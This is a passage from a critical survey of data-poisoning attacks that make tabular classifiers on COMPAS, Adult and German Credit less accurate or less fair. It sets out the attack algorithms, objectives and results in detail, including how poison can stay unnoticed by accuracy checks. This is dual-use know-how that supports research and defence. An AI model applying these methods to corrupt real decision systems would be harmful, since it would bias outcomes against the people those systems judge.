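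The next step turns the constraint into a penalty. In place of a learner that must keep its gap within δ, the attacker imagines one that pays λ for each unit of gap:

choose P to maximise the minimum over θ of [ L(θ; D ∪ P)/n + λ Δ(θ; D ∪ P) ]

For any fixed λ, the minimum of the penalised problem minus the constant λδ is at most the minimum of the constrained problem. Poison that makes the penalised minimum large must therefore make the constrained learner's training loss large too. Chang and colleagues drop λδ because it does not affect which poison is best. The attack then does not depend on the target's tolerance δ, so they use the same poison against every tolerance.

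The combined loss is an upper bound on the clean loss, and the penalised minimum is a lower bound on the combined loss. The penalised minimum can therefore be above or below the clean loss, so a high value does not prove that the clean loss will be high.

The last step makes the gap additive. To measure what one point (x, y) contributes, the attacker calculates the gap that would result from adding εn copies of it to the clean data, which uses the whole budget on that point. The gap for a mixed set of poison is then approximately the average of these values:

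Δ(θ; D ∪ P) ≈ (1/εn) Σ Δ(θ; D ∪ {εn copies of (x, y)}), summed over the points in P

In the example, 100 copies of a misclassified point in the smallest cell give a gap of 0.71, and 100 copies of a misclassified positive point in the larger group give 0.24. Copies of a correctly classified point give zero. For a given model, this measure depends only on which cell a point belongs to and whether the model misclassifies it, so all misclassified points in one cell have the same value. Van and colleagues later objected that the effect of each poisoned point remains hard to quantify.

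### Two algorithms

Both attack algorithms build the poisoned set one point at a time while keeping a running estimate θ of the model that the learner will fit. Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Start from some initial parameters θ.
2. Give every candidate point the score ε ℓ(θ; x, y) + λ Δ(θ; D ∪ {εn copies of (x, y)}).
3. Add the point with the highest score to the poison.
4. Move θ one small gradient step to reduce the clean loss, plus ε times the loss on the new point, plus λ times the gap from its copies.
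5. Repeat from step 2 until the poison holds εn points.

The candidates are the records in a separate attack set, together with label-flipped copies of them under adversarial labelling.

Algorithm 2 differs only in step 4, where it leaves out the gap. Its θ therefore follows an unconstrained model, but points that widen that model's gap still score higher. If λ is zero, the scores don't include fairness either, and the algorithm becomes the online attack on unconstrained models from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Chang and colleagues use this attack as a baseline.

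Algorithm 2 attacks the fair learner more effectively than Algorithm 1, even though it tracks a model trained without the fairness constraint. Chang and colleagues explain that Algorithm 2 takes exact gradient steps on an ordinary loss, whereas Algorithm 1 has to approximate a difficult constrained problem and may settle far from the real fair model or fail to converge. Algorithm 1 also requires a differentiable fairness gap, so they used a support vector machine and replaced the gap with a smooth substitute. For each label, they took the difference between the groups in average linear loss, then averaged the two differences. This substitute can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they kept its weight small, at λ = ε for COMPAS.

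Algorithm 2 never differentiates the gap, so it can compute the true gap and weight it heavily. With λ = 100ε, the score is proportional to ℓ + 100Δ. In the example, the gap term adds 71 for a misclassified point in the smallest cell and 24 for a misclassified positive point in the larger group. The loss term then mostly affects the ranking of points within the same cell, favouring those the model gets most badly wrong.

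Another reason is probably that a fair learner loses accuracy by removing the gap an unconstrained model would have, which is what Algorithm 2 measures. Post-processing even starts from an unconstrained model. A running estimate that already satisfies the constraint has little of this gap.

The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the two algorithms differ in model type, gap measure and weight as well as in the update step. Algorithm 2 reduced accuracy more than Algorithm 1 in all six comparisons on COMPAS at ε = 0.1, but under adversarial sampling on the Adult data, Algorithm 1 did slightly more damage against two of the three fair learners.

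### What the regret theorem guarantees

Chang and colleagues prove a result about how close Algorithm 1 comes to the best possible attack. Let M(P) be the lowest penalised loss that any single model can reach on the clean data with poison P, using the copying approximation for the gap. Let M* be the largest value of M(P) that any choice of poison can produce, and P* the poison that the algorithm chooses. Then

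M* − M(P*) ≤ Regret(εn) / εn

In online learning, a program updates its model after each new data point. Regret is the total loss of the successive models, each measured on the point that arrived next, minus the total loss on the same points of the best single model chosen in hindsight.

The proof treats the attack as a contest in which the algorithm picks the worst point for the current model in each round. The average loss over the rounds is therefore at least M*. The best single model in hindsight has an average loss of exactly M(P*). The difference between these two averages is the average regret, so M(P*) is below M* by at most the average regret. If the model adapts well over the rounds, its regret is low and the poison is close to optimal.

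If the loss and the gap are both convex in θ and the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the shortfall is at most 3Gd/√(εn), where d is the diameter of the permitted parameter range, G is the largest possible gradient, and εn is the number of points the attacker adds. This bound falls slowly as εn grows. At ε = 0.1 on COMPAS, the attacker adds about 211 points and the bound is still about 0.2Gd.

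"Optimal" here refers to the approximate objective, so the theorem does not set a minimum for a real fair learner's errors or unfairness. The true equalized odds gap is not convex, so the explicit bound applies only with the smooth substitute. The bound also requires a shrinking step size, but the experiments used a fixed one of 0.001. The theorem does not cover Algorithm 2, which produced the main results, so the evidence for that attack is experimental.

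### Results on COMPAS

The targets were logistic regression models with race among their features. Chang and colleagues compared an unconstrained model with the reductions approach at two tolerances and with exact post-processing. On average, each run had 2,111 clean training records, 528 test records and 2,639 records for the attacker to choose from. The table gives averages over 100 runs at ε = 0.1 under adversarial sampling with Algorithm 2. The attack used λ = 0 against the unconstrained model and λ = 100ε against the others.

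| Learner | Test accuracy, clean | Test accuracy, attacked | Test gap, clean | Test gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Reductions, δ = 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Reductions, δ = 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Post-processing, δ = 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The attack lowered the unconstrained model's accuracy by 6 points and the stricter reductions model's by 20. Chang and colleagues write that exact fairness led to the largest drop, but at this budget the post-processed model, which is the exactly fair one, lost 16 points. Its final accuracy was the lowest because it started lowest. At ε = 0.2, the accuracy of the fair models approached the level reached by always predicting the more common label, about 61% on the clean data, while the unconstrained model had lost about 10 points.

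Under attack, the order of the test gaps reversed, and the strictest learner had the largest gap. The gaps were also much larger than when the same learners were trained on clean data. The learners still enforced equalized odds on the poisoned training data, so their formal guarantee held. But the attack defeated the purpose of the constraint, because people in one group faced much higher error rates than people with the same label in the other group.

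Several measurements fit the smallest-cell explanation. Most of the points Algorithm 2 chose belonged to the smallest cell, which held 7.2% of the clean data, or about 152 records. If all 211 poisoned points were in that cell and a model misclassified every one, the cell's error rate would be at least 58%. Chang and colleagues trained an unconstrained model on the poisoned data and measured a training gap of 0.54, compared with 0.30 when the attacker chose points at random. In the worked example, exact post-processing turns all of this training gap into a gap among clean people. The measured test gap after post-processing was 0.53.

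The larger group accounted for most of the accuracy loss in the fair models, but the smaller group lost more accuracy in the unconstrained model. The smaller group's accuracy curves are the same for the unconstrained and post-processed models, as expected if post-processing does not change that group's predictions. The reported gap is an absolute value, so it does not show which group had the higher error rate.

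Chang and colleagues label the larger group white and the smaller one black, but they may have swapped the labels. They report 3,175 white defendants among 5,278, while ProPublica, in its own analysis of the records, reported 3,175 black defendants. The mechanism depends on the sizes of the cells, so the accuracy and gap figures are valid either way.

In the baseline with λ = 0, which removes the fairness term from the attacker's scores, the accuracy of the three fair learners still fell to 81.5%, 78.0% and 70.8%, in the order of the table. That is almost as low as with the fairness term, and slightly lower for post-processing. The test gaps were smaller than with the term, at 0.19, 0.30 and 0.27. At this budget, the fairness term therefore did little to lower accuracy, the attack's stated aim, but made the models considerably more unfair. Its effect on accuracy became clearer above ε = 0.1.

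Allowing the attacker to flip labels made little further difference to Algorithm 2. The gaps with adversarial labelling were 0.28, 0.39 and 0.55, and accuracy was at most 3 points lower than with sampling. The attack set already contained many genuine records that suited the attacker's purpose.

Hard examples made the strict learners less fair even without an attacker. When Chang and colleagues added hard examples chosen at random, the fairness gap on test data roughly doubled, to 0.13 for the stricter reductions model and 0.15 for post-processing.

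### Weaker effects on Adult

Chang and colleagues report the same patterns on the Adult census data, averaging over 50 runs with sex as the sensitive attribute, but their numbers support this only in part. At ε = 0.1, adversarial sampling with Algorithm 2 lowered each fair learner's accuracy by about 2 or 3 points. The test gap rose from 0.03 to 0.19 for post-processing, but for reductions it rose only from 0.04 to 0.07 at δ = 0.01 and did not rise at δ = 0.1.

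Adversarial labelling did more harm to accuracy. It left the two strictest learners at about 81%, the same as a constant prediction, while the unconstrained model fell to 89.3%. The gaps were 0.18 at δ = 0.1 and 0.09 for each of the two strictest learners, which did not follow the COMPAS pattern. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen records gave those two learners a gap of 0.24.

Chang and colleagues attribute the weaker sampling results to a shortage of suitable records. On Adult, the smallest cell, women with high incomes, has enough members in the attack set for a budget of only 7.69%, after which the algorithm has to take points from other cells. The shortage is worse in practice because only hard records raise the cell's error rate. Judging by the cell shares in the paper, the attack set held about 610 hard records from the smallest cell on Adult (4% of the clean data) and about 590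 on COMPAS (28%). The training gap on Adult rose until the budget reached about 5% and then fell, as expected if the algorithm had used up the hard records and begun adding easier ones.

### Do fairness and robustness conflict?

Chang and colleagues conclude from these results that fairness and robustness conflict, and they suspect a fundamental trade-off. The best evidence for a conflict is the λ = 0 attack on COMPAS, because its poisoned data was designed without regard to fairness and was the same for every learner. Accuracy under attack was 87.6% with no constraint, 81.5% at δ = 0.1 and 78.0% at δ = 0.01. The last two figures come from the same training method, so the stricter tolerance must account for the difference between them.

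The size of the effect on ordinary data is harder to estimate because the clean and test sets left out the hard examples. Logistic regression is only 66.6% accurate on the full COMPAS data, compared with 53% for a constant prediction. To filter the data, Chang and colleagues trained a more flexible model on the whole dataset, kept the 60% of records with the smallest loss, and split these into the clean training set, the test set and part of the attack set. The other 40%, the hard examples, all went into the attack set, where they made up 2,112 of the 2,639 records.

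The filter affected some cells more than others. The paper's figures imply that the smallest cell had about 820 members in the full data, or 16% of the total, and that the filter classed about 72% of them as hard. The cell made up only 7.2% of the filtered training data. By the formula from Blum and colleagues, a budget of ε = 0.1 can move the error rate of a cell of that size by up to 58 percentage points, compared with 39 at the original share of 16%.

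Adding 211 records to the smallest cell brings its share of the training data back to about 16%, as in the original dataset. The attacker is largely returning people whom the filter removed. The test set contains no such people, so a model that adjusts to them loses accuracy and fairness on the test, though some of those adjustments might be appropriate for the full set of defendants in the original data. Chang and colleagues describe adversarial sampling as adding clean data in a biased way. The records are genuine, but four-fifths of the attack set comes from a part of the population that is missing from the clean and test data.

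The filter on Adult removed only 10% of records, and the effects of sampling were much smaller there. That comparison is suggestive, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. An experiment on unfiltered data would be more informative, but the paper does not include one.

Every target was also a logistic regression. With group membership as a feature, such a model can shift its straight decision boundary for a whole group, but it cannot bend the boundary around a cluster of hard-to-classify records. A more flexible model might fit the poisoned records with less harm to its predictions for everyone else. It might also memorise those records, satisfy the constraint on the training data that way, and be just as unfair to new people.

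The paper appears to have remained a preprint. In *adversarial bias*, the notes to their released code, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) ask readers to cite the June 2020 version. Later researchers have often built on the result without repeating the experiment. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) cites it as evidence about specific learners and examines what limits apply to all learners. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested a newer attack only on models without a fairness constraint.

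Theoretical work supports the suspected trade-off between robustness and fairness under equalized odds. Blum and colleagues prove that, for some populations, even a small share of corrupt data can force a large loss of accuracy under this rule, most of it in the larger group. Randomised predictions do not prevent the loss. This agrees with the experiments, since reductions and post-processing both produce randomised classifiers. Under demographic parity, however, Blum and colleagues find that randomised classifiers largely remove the conflict. Chang and colleagues tested only equalized odds, so their results do not establish a general conflict between robustness and fairness.

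## Influence and anchoring attacks, and a later attack that needs no gradients (2020 to 2025)

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) presented two attacks on ordinary classifiers, six months after Chang and colleagues attacked constrained learners. The influence attack moves poisoned records along a gradient, like the attack by Solans and colleagues, but uses a different measure of disparity. The anchoring attack needs no gradient, because the attacker copies real people's records and gives the copies the opposite label. In November 2025, Chan and Tong released another gradient-free method, the Proportional Fairness Attack, which also works on decision trees.

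Mehrabi and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. One wants to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. The other profits from biased decisions, for example on loans, and wants the bias to go unnoticed.

### A covariance term in an accuracy attack

The original influence attack by Koh and colleagues moves poisoned records to increase a classifier's loss on the test set. Mehrabi and colleagues add a fairness term, so that the attacker maximises

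A(θ) = ℓ(θ) + λ (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) θᵀxᵢ

Here ℓ(θ) is the average prediction loss over the N test cases, s is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group, and λ is the weight of the fairness term. The sum is the covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision boundary. The attacker makes this covariance large, while Zafar and colleagues had their learner keep it small.

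For a linear classifier, the gradient of the covariance with respect to θ is

(1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) xᵢ = p(1 − p)(x̄₁ − x̄₀)

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average feature vectors of the two groups, and p is the advantaged group's share of the test cases. This gradient does not depend on the current model. At every step, the fairness term pushes the parameters in the direction that separates the average advantaged person from the average disadvantaged one. In all three of the datasets that Mehrabi and colleagues used, gender was both the sensitive attribute and one of the classifier's features, so the push includes a direct weight on gender.

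As in the attack by Solans and colleagues, implicit differentiation gives the effect on A of moving a poisoned record x̃. With g as the gradient of A with respect to θ, H as the Hessian of the training loss and η as the step size, each step is

x̃ ← x̃ − η gᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ(θ; x̃, ỹ)/∂θ∂x̃

Koh and colleagues computed H⁻¹g with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of H with vectors. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. They therefore had to replace it with t log(1 + exp((1 − yθᵀx)/t)), a smooth curve that approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks.

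The attacker does not move every poisoned record separately. Koh and colleagues had proved that two distinct points, one per class, can do the work of a scattered attack. Mehrabi and colleagues take the positive point from the advantaged group and the negative point from the disadvantaged group, and the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw the two records at random and copy them until the copies fill the budget.
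2. Fit the classifier to the clean and poisoned data.
3. Move each of the two records one gradient step.
4. If a record has left the region that an outlier detector accepts, replace it with the nearest point inside that region.
5. Update the copies, refit the detector to the clean and poisoned data together, and return to step 2.

Step 4 uses the two detectors that rely on class centres. Both accept the points in a convex region, so there is always a single nearest accepted point. Without a limit on distance, an attacker could move the classifier arbitrarily far.

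Working with two points saves much computation, since each round needs only two gradients instead of one for each poisoned record. It also made the original attack stronger. On the Enron spam data, Koh and colleagues' full attack pushed test error above 20%, while a basic version without the two-point restriction, the smoothed loss and the careful rounding of word counts never exceeded 10%. The full attack raised error from 1% to 8% in classifying images as dogs or fish, but had no appreciable effect in classifying handwritten digits as 1 or 7.

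Koh and colleagues started from records with flipped labels, while the fairness version, as Mehrabi and colleagues describe it, starts from records with their original labels. This could slow the attack, since records the model already classifies well hardly move at first.

### Copies with the opposite label

In the anchoring attack, the attacker targets two real people, an advantaged person with the unfavourable label and a disadvantaged person with the favourable one. The attacker places poisoned records within a distance τ of each target in feature space, giving them the target's group but the opposite label. A learner that fits these records will tend to accept more people who resemble the advantaged target and reject more who resemble the disadvantaged target.

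The attacker adds ε times as many positive poisoned records as there are clean negatives, and ε times as many negative ones as there are clean positives. With 600 positive and 400 negative clean records and ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 40 positive records to the advantaged group and 60 negative records to the disadvantaged group. Koh and colleagues had chosen these proportions to match those produced by flipping the labels of randomly drawn records. The copying pulls the class balance towards an even split, although Chan and Tong describe it as leaving the balance unchanged. In the example, the positive share falls from 60% to 58%, and at ε = 1 it would be half.

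Mehrabi and colleagues give two ways to choose a target. Random anchoring picks one uniformly at random from the eligible people. Non-random anchoring picks the eligible person with the most neighbours, meaning people of the same group and label within a distance σ. The same amount of poison can affect more people when the target has many neighbours, but those neighbours' correct labels also pull the boundary the other way, so the attacker may need more poison.

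The experiments set τ to zero, so each poisoned record was an exact copy of its target except for the label, unless the outlier detector forced it to move. In the example, the training data would contain the advantaged target 41 times, 40 of them with the wrong label. A defender could remove nearly all of this poison by deleting repeated records. Koh and colleagues raise the same objection to their own attack and answer that adding a little random noise to each copy would defeat this defence. In the anchoring attack, a small positive τ would have the same effect.

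Anchoring is much faster than the influence attack because the attacker computes no gradients. But it has no equivalent of λ, so the attacker cannot directly choose how much accuracy to give up for a given amount of disparity.

### Tests on three datasets

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attacks on German Credit, COMPAS and Drug Consumption, using 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. On Drug Consumption, the task was to predict whether someone had ever used cocaine. The classifier minimised hinge loss. They set λ = 1, used budgets up to ε = 1, and measured test error, the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap.

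In the paper's plots, the influence attack on fairness widened both gaps more than any other attack. The accuracy-only version caused many errors but was poor at increasing disparity, which matches the control experiment by Solans and colleagues. Raising λ made the influence attack more damaging to fairness, while at low λ it behaved like the accuracy-only version. The effect of λ was much clearer at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.1. The anchoring attack had a subtler effect on accuracy and in most cases increased disparity more than the loss designed by Solans and colleagues.

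This last comparison tests only the loss, because Mehrabi and colleagues put it into their own influence attack instead of running the original method. That is a reasonable way to compare two objectives under one optimiser, but the loss depends on replacing the true labels with new ones for each group. The newer paper's formula uses ordinary label symbols, and its text does not mention the replacement. If the code kept the true labels, the rival attack was only a reweighted attack on accuracy, and beating it on fairness would prove little.

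The influence attack also had an advantage over a realistic attacker because its objective was a loss on the same test set that Mehrabi and colleagues used to measure the damage. Solans and colleagues instead gave their attacker a separate validation set.

The outlier detector hardly matters at the largest budgets. Koh and colleagues stopped at ε = 0.03 because they argued that real attackers control only a small part of the training data. Their argument that class centres are hard to move depends on that limit. In the example with 400 clean negatives, an attacker at ε = 0.03 adds 18 negative copies, which move the class centre about 4% of the way towards them. At ε = 1, the attacker adds 600 copies, which move the centre 60% of the way, so it is closer to the poison than to the middle of the clean records. A detector fitted to this class may score the clean records as more anomalous than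 the copies.

### Three attempts to reproduce the results

Three teams published attempts to reproduce the paper in 2022 and reached different conclusions. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and found it difficult even with the released code. After partly rewriting the code and making many assumptions, they supported three of the five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title, confirmed most of the claims and published a list of corrections. They found that both attacks harm fairness more than earlier ones did and that λ controls how much accuracy falls. The title of the third team's paper, *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'* by Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022),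 begins with "[¬Re]", which the journal ReScience C uses to mark a failed replication.

One source of disagreement is the stopping rule. Both attacks produce a new poisoned dataset in each round, and the attacker has to choose which one to keep. Tafuro and colleagues tried a different stopping method and found that it changed how well the attacks worked. Chan and Tong later measured the effect of this choice by running random anchoring on a logistic regression for COMPAS at ε = 1 and generating 100 candidate datasets. The demographic parity gap rose by 0.155 when they kept the candidate that gave the highest accuracy, and by 0.608 when they kept the most unfair one. They attribute selection by accuracy to Mehrabi and colleagues and selection by unfairness to Nalmpantis and colleagues, so two teams could run the same attack with the same budget and report very different strengths.

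Nalmpantis and colleagues also used the influence attack to reduce bias. The covariance in A is signed, so reversing the sign of λ makes the added records favour the disadvantaged group. As λ varies, the measured bias passes through zero. Rastegarpanah and colleagues had pointed out the same symmetry between repair and attack in recommender systems.

### A learner that later papers call fair

Mehrabi and colleagues attacked a learner with no fairness constraint. The covariance appears only in the attacker's objective, and the classifier in the inner problem minimises only prediction loss. Later papers have nevertheless described the target as a fair model. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2024) calls the work a successful attack on "fair logistic regression", and *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on a different kind of attack, refers to "classifiers trained with fairness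 constraints".

These experiments are evidence that an unprotected classifier can become less fair, but they did not test fair training. It is easy to mistake them for evidence that fair training fails, because the attacker's extra term comes from a well-known fairness constraint.

### Labels that match the group

The gradient-based attacks need a model whose training loss the attacker can differentiate, which rules out decision trees. Chan and Tong's Proportional Fairness Attack avoids this requirement. They start from the most unfair classifier possible, which accepts everyone in the advantaged group and rejects everyone else, so its prediction Ŷ equals the group S. Its demographic parity gap and equalized odds gap are both 1. To push a learner towards this classifier, the attacker adds records with Y = 1 in the advantaged group and Y = 0 in the disadvantaged group.

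Chan and Tong prove that this works on naive Bayes, given enough poison. For a person in group s with features x₁ to x_K, a naive Bayes classifier predicts the label s when the following product is greater than 1:

[P(Y = s) / P(Y = 1 − s)] × [P(S = s | Y = s) / P(S = s | Y = 1 − s)] × Πᵢ [P(Xᵢ = xᵢ | Y = s) / P(Xᵢ = xᵢ | Y = 1 − s)]

The attacker controls all three factors:

- Adding suitable numbers of records to the two groups makes the labels equally common, so the ratio of label frequencies becomes 1.
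- Each matching record increases the share of group s among people with the label s, or reduces its share among people with the other label. The ratio for the group therefore grows without limit.
- If the attacker draws each feature of the added records uniformly from its possible values, the features eventually carry no information about the label. Their ratios all approach 1.

With enough poison, the product exceeds 1 for every person and the classifier predicts Ŷ = S.

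To illustrate what "enough" means, suppose two groups of 50 people have 30 positive labels in group 1 and 20 in group 0. Group 1 supplies 30 of the 50 positives and 20 of the 50 negatives, so its ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The attacker then adds 50 matching records to each group, positive for group 1 and negative for group 0. Group 1 now supplies 80 of 100 positives and 20 of 100 negatives, so its ratio rises to 0.8/0.2 = 4. A person in group 1 now gets the unfavourable prediction only if their other features favour it by more than 4 to 1, up from 1.5 to 1 before the attack.

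That shift took as many poisoned records as clean ones, and a person with strongly unfavourable features would still get the unfavourable prediction. Raising the ratio to 100 would take 1,970 matching records per group, or 39 times the clean data. The theorem assumes an unlimited budget and does not specify how much is enough, but the experiments stop at ε = 1. The proof also assumes that each feature has a fixed set of possible values, but Chan and Tong's experiments used Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a normal distribution to each feature.

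### Building the poison without gradients

Random feature values would use up a realistic budget quickly, so the attack mostly relabels real people. A surrogate model guides the choice:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Choose a group s to add to.
3. Draw real records from that group for which the surrogate predicts the other label, 1 − s.
4. Give these records the label s and add them to the poison.
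5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

If the surrogate already predicts s for the whole group, the attacker uses random features instead. The attack treats the surrogate as a black box, so it can use any classifier. The attacker still needs to know which kind of model the victim will train, since Chan and Tong left mismatched surrogates to later work.

The records in step 3 are those on which the model does not yet follow the rule Ŷ = S. In naive Bayes, adding such a record with the label s raises the score of s for people with those features and lowers the score of the other label. Chan and Tong argue that this also weakens the link between features and labels. Their proof that the link disappears covers only uniformly random features, so the evidence for the practical attack comes from experiments. Against Gaussian naive Bayes, relabelled real records produced much larger gaps than random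 ones, at a similar or higher error rate. Choosing records by the surrogate's prediction instead of their true label made little difference at small budgets but helped as the budget grew.

For step 2, Chan and Tong propose a disparity margin. They ignore the other features and define, for each group,

M_s = P(Y = 1, S = s) − P(Y = 0, S = s)

The disparity margin is |M₁ − M₀|. The attacker computes the margin that would result from adding n matching records to each group in turn, and chooses the group that gives the larger margin.

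As printed, this rule always gives the two groups equal scores. In the example, M₁ is 0.1 and M₀ is −0.1, so the margin is 0.2. Adding either 50 positive records to group 1 or 50 negative records to group 0 raises it to 70/150, or about 0.47. The results are equal for any dataset because adding n records either way increases both the numerator and the total by n. The published pseudocode resolves a tie by adding the records to the disadvantaged group, but the actual program may compute something else. The paper's ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, do not test the choice of group, so there is no evidence on how much that choice contributes.

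The attacker generates many candidate datasets in this way, 100 in the experiments, and keeps the best one according to a score on held-out data:

score = (relative change in unfairness) + α (relative change in accuracy) + β (relative change in accuracy, if negative)

Unfairness is the average of the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps. Chan and Tong set α and β to 0.5, so each percentage point of relative accuracy loss cancels one percentage point of relative growth in unfairness. But unfairness can change far more than accuracy in relative terms. If the average gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8, the score rises by 3, while a fall in accuracy from 67% to 40% lowers it by only 0.4. Doubling the gap would outweigh any accuracy loss short of 100%. With these settings, the score does little to protect accuracy when the clean model has a small gap.

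### Results with as much poison as clean data

Chan and Tong tested four kinds of classifier on the same three datasets, again with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table shows the change from the clean model at ε = 1 under their attack and under random anchoring. For random anchoring, they kept the most unfair of the 100 candidates.

| Dataset | Classifier | Parity gap, anchoring | Accuracy, anchoring | Parity gap, Proportional Fairness Attack | Accuracy, Proportional Fairness Attack |
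|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Naive Bayes | +0.046 | −0.065 | +0.273 | −0.410 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | +0.372 | −0.065 | +0.782 | −0.235 |
| German Credit | Decision tree | −0.041 | −0.100 | +0.637 | −0.215 |
| German Credit | Nearest neighbours | −0.083 | −0.015 | +0.152 | −0.185 |
| Drug Consumption | Naive Bayes | +0.340 | −0.112 | +0.776 | −0.405 |
| Drug Consumption | Logistic regression | +0.385 | −0.145 | +0.787 | −0.244 |
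| Drug Consumption | Decision tree | +0.027 | −0.132 | +0.575 | −0.205 |
| Drug Consumption | Nearest neighbours | +0.035 | −0.070 | +0.672 | −0.249 |
| COMPAS | Naive Bayes | +0.259 | −0.065 | +0.776 | −0.419 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | +0.608 | −0.134 | +0.768 | −0.281 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | −0.057 | −0.017 | +0.775 | −0.306 |
| COMPAS | Nearest neighbours | +0.044 | −0.055 | +0.114 | −0.044 |

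The new attack widened the parity gap more than anchoring did in every row. In four of the twelve settings, the equalized odds gap reached its maximum of 1, which never happened with anchoring.

The difference is clearest on decision trees, where anchoring moved the parity gap very little and sometimes narrowed it. This is probably because anchoring puts all its poisoned records in two places. A tree can isolate two small regions with a few splits and leave its other predictions alone, while a logistic regression has a single straight boundary, so moving it affects predictions elsewhere too. A nearest-neighbours classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training records, also changes its predictions only near the poisoned records. The Proportional Fairness Attack relabels real people throughout the data, so a tree has no small region to isolate. This doesn't explain why nearest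 neighbours resisted the attack so well on COMPAS.

Non-random anchoring gave exactly the same figures whether Chan and Tong selected from its 100 candidates by accuracy or by unfairness. The candidates were presumably identical, because the attack always targets the person with the most neighbours. Random anchoring had 100 chances to find a good target and non-random anchoring had only one, so the comparison is uneven.

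The experiments omit the influence attack on fairness, which Mehrabi and colleagues had found to be their strongest method. It cannot attack a tree, but it could have been compared with the new attack on logistic regression. The results therefore show that the new attack beats anchoring, but not that it beats the best earlier attack on models where both can run.

### How visible the attack would be

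Chan and Tong call their method stealthy and describe its effect on accuracy as comparable to or slightly worse than that of earlier attacks. This doesn't match the table at ε = 1, where the new attack lowered accuracy by more than 18 percentage points in eleven of the twelve settings, while anchoring never lowered it by more than 15.

On COMPAS, 55% of the records have the positive label, so always predicting that label is right 55% of the time. Chang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67% for logistic regression on the full COMPAS data. If the clean model here was about as accurate, the attack reduced its accuracy to about 39%. Even if the figures are relative changes, its accuracy would be about 48%, still below 55%. Any developer who checked the model on trustworthy data would notice the drop.

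The attack also did more damage than its goal required. The group sizes and label rates in the paper imply that a classifier that predicts from gender alone would be right for about 51% of people on COMPAS. An accuracy of 39% suggests that the model also made systematic mistakes within each group. The attacker's choice of records could cause this. In the disadvantaged group, the attacker takes people the surrogate predicts to be positive and relabels them as negative. In the advantaged group, the attacker takes people it predicts to be negative and relabels them as positive. With as many relabelled records as clean ones, the model may learn that favourable features predict an unfavourable outcome.

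The paper's best evidence of stealth comes from one of its baselines. When Chan and Tong selected random anchoring by accuracy, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on COMPAS by 0.003 and raised the equalized odds gap by 0.336. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack. The Proportional Fairness Attack may be harder to detect at smaller budgets or with larger values of α and β, which moved its results closer to those of selection by accuracy.

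### Constrained learners remain untested

Chan and Tong attacked only models trained without fairness constraints, reasoning that many deployed systems have no fairness protection, and left fairness-constrained models to later work. No direct successor to their attack appears to have been published by early December 2026. Ruiz Guinazu tested fairness-constrained models in 2026, but with other attacks. *Fairis* (2026) addresses fairness poisoning in federated training, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

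A constrained learner would probably respond differently. The classifier Ŷ = S has a demographic parity gap of 1 on any dataset that contains both groups, poisoned or clean, so a learner that requires a smaller gap cannot output this classifier. To defeat such a constraint, an attacker has to make an unfair classifier look fair on the training data, as Chang and colleagues did. Records whose labels match their group instead make the disparity in the training data more obvious. A learner that limits the actual gap might lose accuracy rather than become unfair. One that limits only the covariance could still become unfair, as such a model did in Ruiz Guinazu's experiments.

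## One attack method for both demographic parity and equalized odds (2021)

In October 2021, Van and colleagues released an attack that works on learners constrained by either demographic parity or equalized odds. Chang and colleagues had attacked learners under equalized odds only, and their stated aim was to lower accuracy. The newer method lets the attacker shift the aim between accuracy and fairness. Van and colleagues published the work in 2022 at DASFAA, a database conference.

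### An objective with two terms

The attacker chooses the poison P to maximise, on clean data,

α ℓ(θ*) + (1 − α) γ ℓ_f(θ*)

Here θ* is the model that the fair learner fits to the clean and poisoned data together, ℓ is its prediction loss, and ℓ_f measures its fairness gap. At α = 1 the attack targets only accuracy, and at α = 0 it targets only fairness. The factor γ puts the two terms on one scale. Van and colleagues set it to the prediction loss divided by the fairness loss, both measured on the clean training data. If these losses are 0.30 and 0.10, γ is 3, and at α = 0.5 a 10% rise in either loss adds the same amount to the objective.

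Van and colleagues then replace the clean data in this objective with the clean and poisoned data together, as Chang and colleagues did. The replacement can only raise the total prediction loss, but the added records can either narrow or widen a fairness gap. The learner also keeps this particular gap within its tolerance δ, so if the attacker evaluated the fairness term on the real learner, no poison could push it above δ.

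Like Chang and colleagues' Algorithm 1, the attack therefore scores poisoning data against a running estimate of the model. This estimate is penalized by λ for each unit of fairness gap, but its gap can exceed δ.

### Smooth stand-ins for the two rules

Updating the estimated model requires a gradient, which the true gaps do not provide. For demographic parity, Van and colleagues use the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance from the decision boundary, the same quantity that Zafar and colleagues constrain. For equalized odds, they use the average difference in linear loss, as Chang and colleagues had in Algorithm 1:

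½ Σ_y | R(y, S = 0) − R(y, S = 1) |

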